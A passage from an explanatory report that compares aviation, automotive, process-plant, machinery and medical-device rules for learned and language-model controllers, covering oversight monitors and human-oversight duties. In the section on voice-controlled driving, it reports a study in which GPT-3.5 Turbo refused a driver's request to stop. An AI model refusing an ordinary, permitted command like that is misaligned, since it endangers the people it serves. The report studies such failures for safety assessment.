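| FAA roadmap | 2024 | Principles and plans | Published strategy |

EASA says the objectives in Issue 2 are usable but not yet definitive guidance. They can still affect a project because EASA applies its concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements an authority adds when existing rules do not cover a feature.

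EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The paper's additions include symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. EASA treats symbolic AI separately from ordinary software because the program works out its own chain of inferences.

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, the draft EASA publishes before changing the rules. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory team at CAE, a flight-training company, describes the proposal as a new set of high-level requirements that do not depend on a particular technology. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September applicants were still waiting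 for EASA's responses to comments on the first notice. The second notice is to contain the requirements for individual domains, so a company designing a learned cockpit function today can't yet know exactly which rules will apply to it.

### Language models in Proposed Issue 03

The proposed paper covers generative language models, but only for specific tasks in defined contexts. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that applicants could use off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and a careful evaluation of performance. Applicants would have to rely mainly on this evaluation to justify using a model, because they usually can't inspect the supplier's training data.

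EASA's existing guidance also focuses on fixed models, so an operator would probably need its own frozen copy of the language model. Under these terms, it looks feasible to use a language model to suggest a cruising altitude, but not to fly the aircraft with nothing to overrule it.

A language model used only on the ground can face lighter requirements. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. If engineers rely on the output without that check, they should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. A language model that drafts rewards for reinforcement learning, as in Eureka, could therefore go without qualification if engineers fully and independently verified its output.

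### Supervision without a person on board

At Level 3, the proposed paper offers two forms of oversight, both intended to satisfy the AI Act's human oversight requirement. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person.

Delegated oversight resembles the monitors used in runtime assurance. Both are better suited to hazards that a simple instrument can measure than to hazards that require a person's general judgment.

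It is also unclear whether EASA's approach satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act, which calls for human oversight. The approach may be defensible if people design the oversight system, set its limits and review its records, but others could reasonably read the article more strictly.

### Credit for making flight safer

Aviation authorities have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents that it prevents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal that would allow the required assurance level to fall by one if an applicant shows that an AI function makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

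Suppose turbulence seriously injures people on ten flights per 100 million flight hours. An AI warning system prevents five of these cases but causes one by prompting a bad manoeuvre, so the total falls to six. This is a strong argument for accepting level C, because developing the system to level B might delay it for years, and the preventable injuries would continue in the meantime.

But the applicant has to know how many injuries the system causes. If it causes six instead of one, the total rises to eleven and the system does net harm. Six cases in 100 million hours would still be within the usual limit of about 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure, so checking that limit alone would not reveal the mistake. A lower assurance level also means less scrutiny of the design, which makes such a mistake more likely. Trials in which the system runs without influencing the flight, which EASA calls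 shadow operations, could help measure both numbers before anyone relies on the system.

### The joint industry standard

Applicants would prefer one method that both authorities accept, like DO-178C for ordinary software. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, has been writing one for machine learning. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

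The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers airborne and air-traffic systems that use supervised learning and do not change in service. Developers may not use it if the hazard analysis results in an assurance level above C. It also leaves out human factors and information security, so it would not cover a pilot's over-reliance on a model or an attacker who inserts text into a prompt.

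The standard treats one or more models and the software that prepares their data as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent. System engineers assign it requirements and an assurance level, much as they would for any other part. Once the learning work is complete, the usual software and hardware standards apply to the code and the computer.

If this standard were combined with the proposed safety credit, it would be unclear whether to apply the standard to a function's level from the hazard analysis or to its reduced level. For example, a function that starts at level B might drop to C because of its net safety benefit. The standard would admit that function only if the reduced level counts.

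The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed it as a draft in October, with a target of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, so applicants with a learned control policy will have to wait longer for an agreed method.

### The FAA and a cruise-altitude adviser

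The FAA's clearest example so far is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe it as a compact neural network that replaces a slower conventional algorithm and suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Its assurance level is D because a wrong suggestion should have only minor effects and the pilot makes the decision.

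Collins gave the FAA a paper that described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. They then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations and recorded this in an approved issue paper, which the FAA uses for novel questions. The approval covers the method of compliance, and a particular product would still need its own approval.

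A controller would be harder to assess than this network was. At level D, the applicant does not have to measure structural coverage. The network also replaced an existing algorithm, so engineers could presumably compare its answers with the algorithm's, whereas there is no table of correct answers for flying a damaged aircraft. The agreement shows that an authority can assess a learned function under existing procedures, but it is weak evidence that the same approach will work at level A.

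In Europe, CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, expected that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. This forecast does not show that EASA approved the system.

### A team-mate or a tool?

EASA and the FAA also describe the pilot's relationship with AI differently. At Level 2B, EASA allows for a system that shares goals and situational awareness with the pilot, which it calls human-AI teaming. The FAA tells designers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a human. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot or part of the crew's teamwork.

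The FAA gives two reasons not to describe an AI system as a colleague. When a machine takes over a task from the pilot, responsibility for that task moves to the designer, and calling the machine a colleague obscures this. The description may also lead pilots to expect human mistakes, but software fails in other ways, and a pilot can't reason or negotiate with a faulty autopilot.

EASA's levels do not assign responsibility to the machine, and a shared display of goals could help a pilot notice when a goal is wrong. But the FAA's warning seems especially relevant to language models, because their fluent replies make them easy to mistake for someone who understands.

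### Objections and replies

Manufacturers worry most about having to certify the same function twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that the added cost could make learned systems uneconomic and delay those that improve safety. They want the authorities to adopt the joint standard, recognise each other's findings and run pilot projects together. Bezzecchi and colleagues' employers would benefit from all three, but the concern about repeated certification is reasonable because an aircraft sold worldwide needs approval from many authorities.

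The FAA and EASA have promised to cooperate. Their leaders will regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). These reviews may expose differences earlier, but they do not oblige either authority to accept the other's evidence.

The FAA objects that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model and covers the finished product too little. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the deployed model and show that the model meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. SAE International and EUROCAE reply that the standard is also based on performance because it sets thresholds that the model has to reach.

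Both kinds of evidence are useful for the camera that estimates gaps. Even with a perfect record of the training process, engineers need test results to know how often the finished network is wrong. But the network may score well even if the team collected all its images in summer, which engineers could learn from the process records.

EASA is more concerned about timing, because it needs the standard to support its rulemaking under the AI Act. The delay in publication from June to December 2026 has made that harder. The committee could probably have published sooner by narrowing the scope further, but then even more applicants would have had to negotiate their own methods case by case.

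The people who would work with these systems have doubts too. In an EASA survey of aviation professionals, two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the AI scenarios they saw, which is a weaker finding than two-thirds opposing AI in aviation. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* lists accountability and the loss of human skills among their concerns. Soudain replied that trust is critical and that the survey showed the need for balanced regulation. His reply addresses accountability better than the loss of skills, because naming a responsible person does not keep pilots in practice.

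## What do the rules for vehicles, plants, machines and medical devices require?

Who examines a learned controller, and how closely, depends on the industry. Aviation authorities approve each aircraft design before it enters service. European carmakers also need an authority's approval before they sell a new type of car, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles. In Europe, the operator of a large chemical site has to send the authorities a safety report, while many machine makers assess their own products.

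### Hazards with and without a fault

Carmakers rely on several voluntary standards, which approval authorities commonly accept as evidence of good practice. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed.

Suppose a car uses a neural network to detect lorries in camera images. If a memory error changes one of the network's weights and it stops detecting them, that is a fault under ISO 26262, and engineers can guard against it with error-correcting memory. If the weights are intact but the network misses a white lorry against a bright sky, there is no fault to repair, and ISO 21448 applies. The training data may have contained too few such scenes.

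Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They address known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and use tests and simulation to look for unknown ones. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Most mistakes of a trained network fall under this standard, and the argument is difficult to make for them because engineers can't tell how many hazards remain undiscovered.

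ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adapts both standards to components that use AI. It covers the component's whole life, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring after sale. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, centres on the safety case. It lists topics that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark.

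These standards permit a trained network to drive the car if the evidence is good enough, but they don't specify how much evidence is required. Carmakers and authorities therefore needed a common set of rules.

### The UN rules on automated driving

A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, but the two follow different legal routes.

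UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before about 30 January 2027. The other document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also covers countries with different systems, including the United States. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains that each country must then decide whether to put all or part of the regulation into national law.

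Both documents allow the system to take over the whole driving task. If it cannot continue and nobody is ready to drive, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", for example by stopping on the shoulder.

The rules for handing control to a person are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that tracks vehicle regulation and summarises the working papers, describes an October 2026 proposal from Canada, three European countries and a road-safety group. Under the proposal, the system should give up control gradually as the driver takes over, and take it back if the car responds unsafely. The proposal would also clarify that, for some features, the system should begin the handover only if it determines that the user is available to drive. This could prevent a half-asleep passenger from taking the wheel at 72 km/h, but it would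 also let the software delay a human override.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the rules rely for evidence more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on tests with a pass mark. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators and test tracks give credible results. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft sets no single performance figure for this. The draft guidance leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison.

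This flexibility makes sense, since no fixed list of tests could cover all traffic situations, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's skill. A British review of Regulation No. 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements had no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa. Two authorities could therefore examine the same car and reach different conclusions.

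Monitoring in service is meant to catch what the first assessment missed. The European Commission tested whether simple measurements could warn of danger before a crash, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly indicated which was more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most alarms would still be false, because normal driving is far more common than crashing.

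Several governments have rules of their own:

- China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.
- The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it last consolidated in March 2026.
- In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until at least July 2027 on an update of its guidance, which is voluntary.

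The FIA, the international motoring federation, seems right to treat the UN rules as a beginning. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* warns against reading them as definitive validation of the technology.

### End-to-end driving and retrained models

The UN rules do not prohibit end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does all the driving, from interpreting the camera images to deciding what the car does. The safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the rules technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), meaning that an end-to-end model has to meet the same requirements as a system built from separate modules.

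These rules may be harder to meet with an end-to-end model. If a car with separate detection and planning software hits a pedestrian, investigators can check whether the detector missed her or the planner failed to respond to her. After the Tempe crash, for example, the NTSB could trace how the software had classified the victim second by second. An end-to-end model may keep no such record. Japan raised this problem in October 2026, along with the difficulty of reproducing a model's behaviour. It also listed benefits of end-to-end models, including more flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps.

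Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then deciding whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then changing the text. The subject is on the agenda for the first meeting of a working group, planned for December 2026 in The Hague, and the group has until January 2029 to deliver amendments (GlobalAutoRegs). Until then, each authority has to decide for itself what it will accept as an explanation of the model's behaviour.

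According to a UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems in cars do not learn on the road. If a manufacturer retrains a model, it has to verify and validate the result as a new version. The new version also needs a new assessment, and the update has to follow UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates.

The Netherlands has suggested a lighter approach for AI. An authority would examine how the company manages its data, training, testing and updates, and would not have to approve every new model. Repairs for dangerous defects could then reach vehicles sooner. But the authority would be relying on the company's procedures when it has the least evidence about the product, because a new version has driven few miles.

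### When a language model hears "stop"

A language model that takes part in driving would have to meet the same requirements. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examined how the car standards apply to such a model. They used the software of Talk2Drive, Purdue's voice-controlled car. For each of four language models, they spoke 30 requests into a laptop and measured the time from speech to command.

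| Language model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered at 20 m/s in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 92 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 91 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 105 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Over 17.5 s | 105 s | 2.1 km |

The longest delay matters more for safety than the average. Feakins and colleagues treat delay as a problem that falls under ISO 21448, because a model that answers too late may be working as its developers intended.

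In one case the driver asked the car to stop, and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. In another, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the speech software passed on nothing, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but 30 requests per model are far too few to measure how often. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and a newer one may well carry out the request.

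ISO/PAS 8800 covers the refusal under value alignment, meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and intentions. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on value alignment in the standard. One suggested method is to specify the values, which for a purchased language model usually means writing them into the prompt. Limits written into the prompt are authority by instruction, the weaker of the two kinds of limit described earlier.

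The carmaker also has little access to the model's training data and design. The ISO standards assume that the manufacturer can trace a component through its whole development, which a company that rents a language model usually cannot do. Feakins and colleagues conclude that the safety argument for such a system is still incomplete. Engineers can at least keep the most urgent commands away from the language model. Conventional software could recognise the word "stop", or the driver could press the brake pedal.

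### Two separate systems in a plant

A chemical reactor normally has two systems. The ordinary controller holds temperature and pressure at their targets, and a separate safety system closes the feed valve if the pressure passes a limit. IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, mainly covers the safety system. If the two systems are sufficiently separate, engineers don't have to develop the ordinary controller to a safety integrity level.

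In exchange, the standard limits how much they may trust it. They may not claim that the ordinary controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Suppose it fails at that rate and the safety function fails on one call in 1,000. The accident rate is then about

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

An unverified language model could therefore choose the reactor's target temperature, provided the safety function can override it, as in the Simplex architecture. But the calculation depends on how often the safety function has to act. If the language model drove the pressure to its limit once a year, accidents would become roughly ten times as frequent, even though the safety function had not changed. If the pressure reached its limit more than once a year, IEC 61508 would grade the safety function by failures per hour, a stricter measure than failures per call.

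AI is less accepted inside the safety function. IEC 61508 lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at its three highest safety integrity levels. That entry is older than today's neural networks and gives little guidance on how to assess one, so ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It classifies uses of AI by how they relate to the safety function. The examples apply its definitions to the reactor.

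| Usage level | Role of the AI | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | Decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decision | Checks the pressure sensor for signs of wear |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | Drafts the valve's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Sets the target temperature |
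| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Summarises maintenance reports |

The report also divides AI techniques into three classes. Class I can be certified with existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known set of methods that is sufficient. A large language model would probably belong in Class III, so it would be very hard to justify at level A1. At level C, the plant's engineers would mainly have to show that the model cannot disable the safety function or trigger it too often.

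TR 5469 offers guidance and sets no requirements. A successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, aims to supply them.

If engineers change a safety function, IEC 61508 requires them to analyse the effects and repeat every affected development step. A new language model at level C could double how often the pressure reaches its limit, even though the model lies outside the safety function and replacing it may look like a minor change. A careful operator would measure that frequency again after each update.

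### The security agencies' warning

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on AI in plants and infrastructure. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) carries the name of the American agency that led the work. It uses the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into layers:

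- Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators.
- Level 1 contains the local controllers.
- Levels 2 and 3 supervise a single process and the whole site.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

According to CISA, companies typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and does not prohibit anything. CISA's firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

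CISA bases this mainly on concerns about reliability. A language model can invent a plausible but false answer, which may lead an operator to run the plant in an unsafe state. Its answers can also vary, so the same alarm may produce different advice on different days.

Other reasons apply to machine learning in general. A model can become less accurate when the plant changes its process and new data no longer resemble the training data. Engineers may not be able to tell why it made a mistake, which delays repairs and complicates audits. The model may also be too slow for the control loop. False alarms tire operators, and operators who rely on AI for years may forget how to run the plant without it.

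The agencies also worry about attackers, because every new connection between the plant and an outside network is a possible way in. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back.

When AI takes part in control, CISA recommends keeping a person in the loop and limiting what the AI may do without one. The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should also log the AI's decisions under a separate identity so investigators can tell them from human commands. CISA warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices them, which is a good reason not to rely on human oversight alone.

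### The case for supervisory use

Researchers who test language models as supervisors accept most of these facts but think the models can still be useful above a conventional inner loop. Du and Chan's slow supervisor has this design, and the trials by Joo and Kim and by Vyas and Mercangöz give the idea some support.

CISA's strongest warning is about safety decisions, which the researchers leave to conventional systems. The remaining disagreement is over whether a language model should issue commands without a person's approval. CISA's caution looks justified at present, because an operator can learn very little from so few trials about failures that occur once in several years.

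But the researchers' concern about human approval is reasonable, since operators may approve routine proposals by habit. For a slow process with a well-tested safety function, automatic changes within narrow limits may be no more dangerous than routine human approval. A plant could test this by recording the model's proposals for a year without acting on them. CISA also admits that the rules are immature, since current AI standards mostly cover ordinary computer systems.

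### Machines with learned safety functions

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation contains special rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

Suppose a factory robot slows down when a neural network detects a person nearby on camera. The network performs a safety function, so if it keeps learning in service, the manufacturer can't approve it without an examination by an independent assessment body. This rule does not apply if the same kind of network only chooses which box the robot lifts next. As in TR 5469, the category depends more on what the network is used for than on its algorithm.

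It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that the manufacturer freezes before sale. A narrow reading excludes it because a frozen network does not evolve, but a broad reading includes any safety function produced by machine learning. A cautious manufacturer would probably plan for an independent assessment.

The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

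Engineers can enforce the movement space with conventional joint limits. The defined task is harder to enforce for a robot that accepts any written instruction. The household robot with the bleach stays within its movement space, and "clean the bathroom" may be exactly the task its maker defined. To comply meaningfully, the manufacturer would have to define the tasks narrowly or restrict what the robot can reach.

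A change made to a machine after sale legally counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new risk that calls for additional protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again. A factory that replaces the language model in its robots could therefore become their legal manufacturer without intending to.

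### Medical devices that change according to a plan

An automated insulin system is a feedback controller that regulates a patient's glucose. A sensor takes a reading every few minutes, software calculates a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. The software controls the dose directly, even while the patient is asleep, and an overdose can kill. IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for medical devices of this kind, therefore requires a fallback mode for when automatic control cannot continue.

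The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated use. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application, which fits badly with software that a company wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's guidance describes three parts:

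1. a description of the changes the company intends to make;
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

For the insulin system, a plan might let the company retrain the part that predicts glucose but not change the maximum dose. The protocol might require a test on data from 500 patients, in which the new version must not produce dangerously low glucose readings more often than the old one. If it passes, the company can release it without a new application; otherwise, patients keep the old version.

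If none of the 500 patients in the test suffers a severe event, the rule of three shows only that the true rate of such events is below about 0.6% per patient. The plan works best for small improvements to a device that already has a good record.

Such a plan gives the regulator more control than the Dutch proposal for cars would. Under the Dutch proposal, an authority would judge how a company manages its models, while the FDA agrees in advance to particular changes and to the tests each version must pass. A company would find it hard to write such a plan for a language model that a supplier can replace without notice, because the company could not describe the change beforehand or test it before it reached patients. The company would need its own fixed copy of the model.

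### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and lists the new dates.

AI systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself have until 2 December 2027 to comply. These uses include AI as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft remain under their own rules, as described earlier.

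The Act also has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

### The sectors compared

| | Who may hold authority | Main evidence | When the model changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (UN rules) | The system may do all the driving, but must be able to reach a safe stop | Safety management, safety case, credible tests, monitoring in service | Retraining creates a new version that needs a new assessment; the Netherlands proposes a lighter approach | Regulation No. 185 in force no earlier than about 30 January 2027 |
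| Plants (IEC 61508, CISA) | Conventional safety functions have the last word; CISA advises against language models for safety decisions | Safety integrity level of the safety function; proof that it is separate from control | Engineers analyse the effects and repeat the affected steps | IEC 61508 in use; CISA's advice is voluntary |
| Machines (EU) | Learned safety functions may act within a defined task and movement space | Independent assessment if the safety function is self-evolving | Unplanned changes that create new risks can require a new assessment | From 20 January 2027 |
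| Medical devices (US) | The device may act within its authorised use | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for that use | Changes within an approved plan need no new application | In use |
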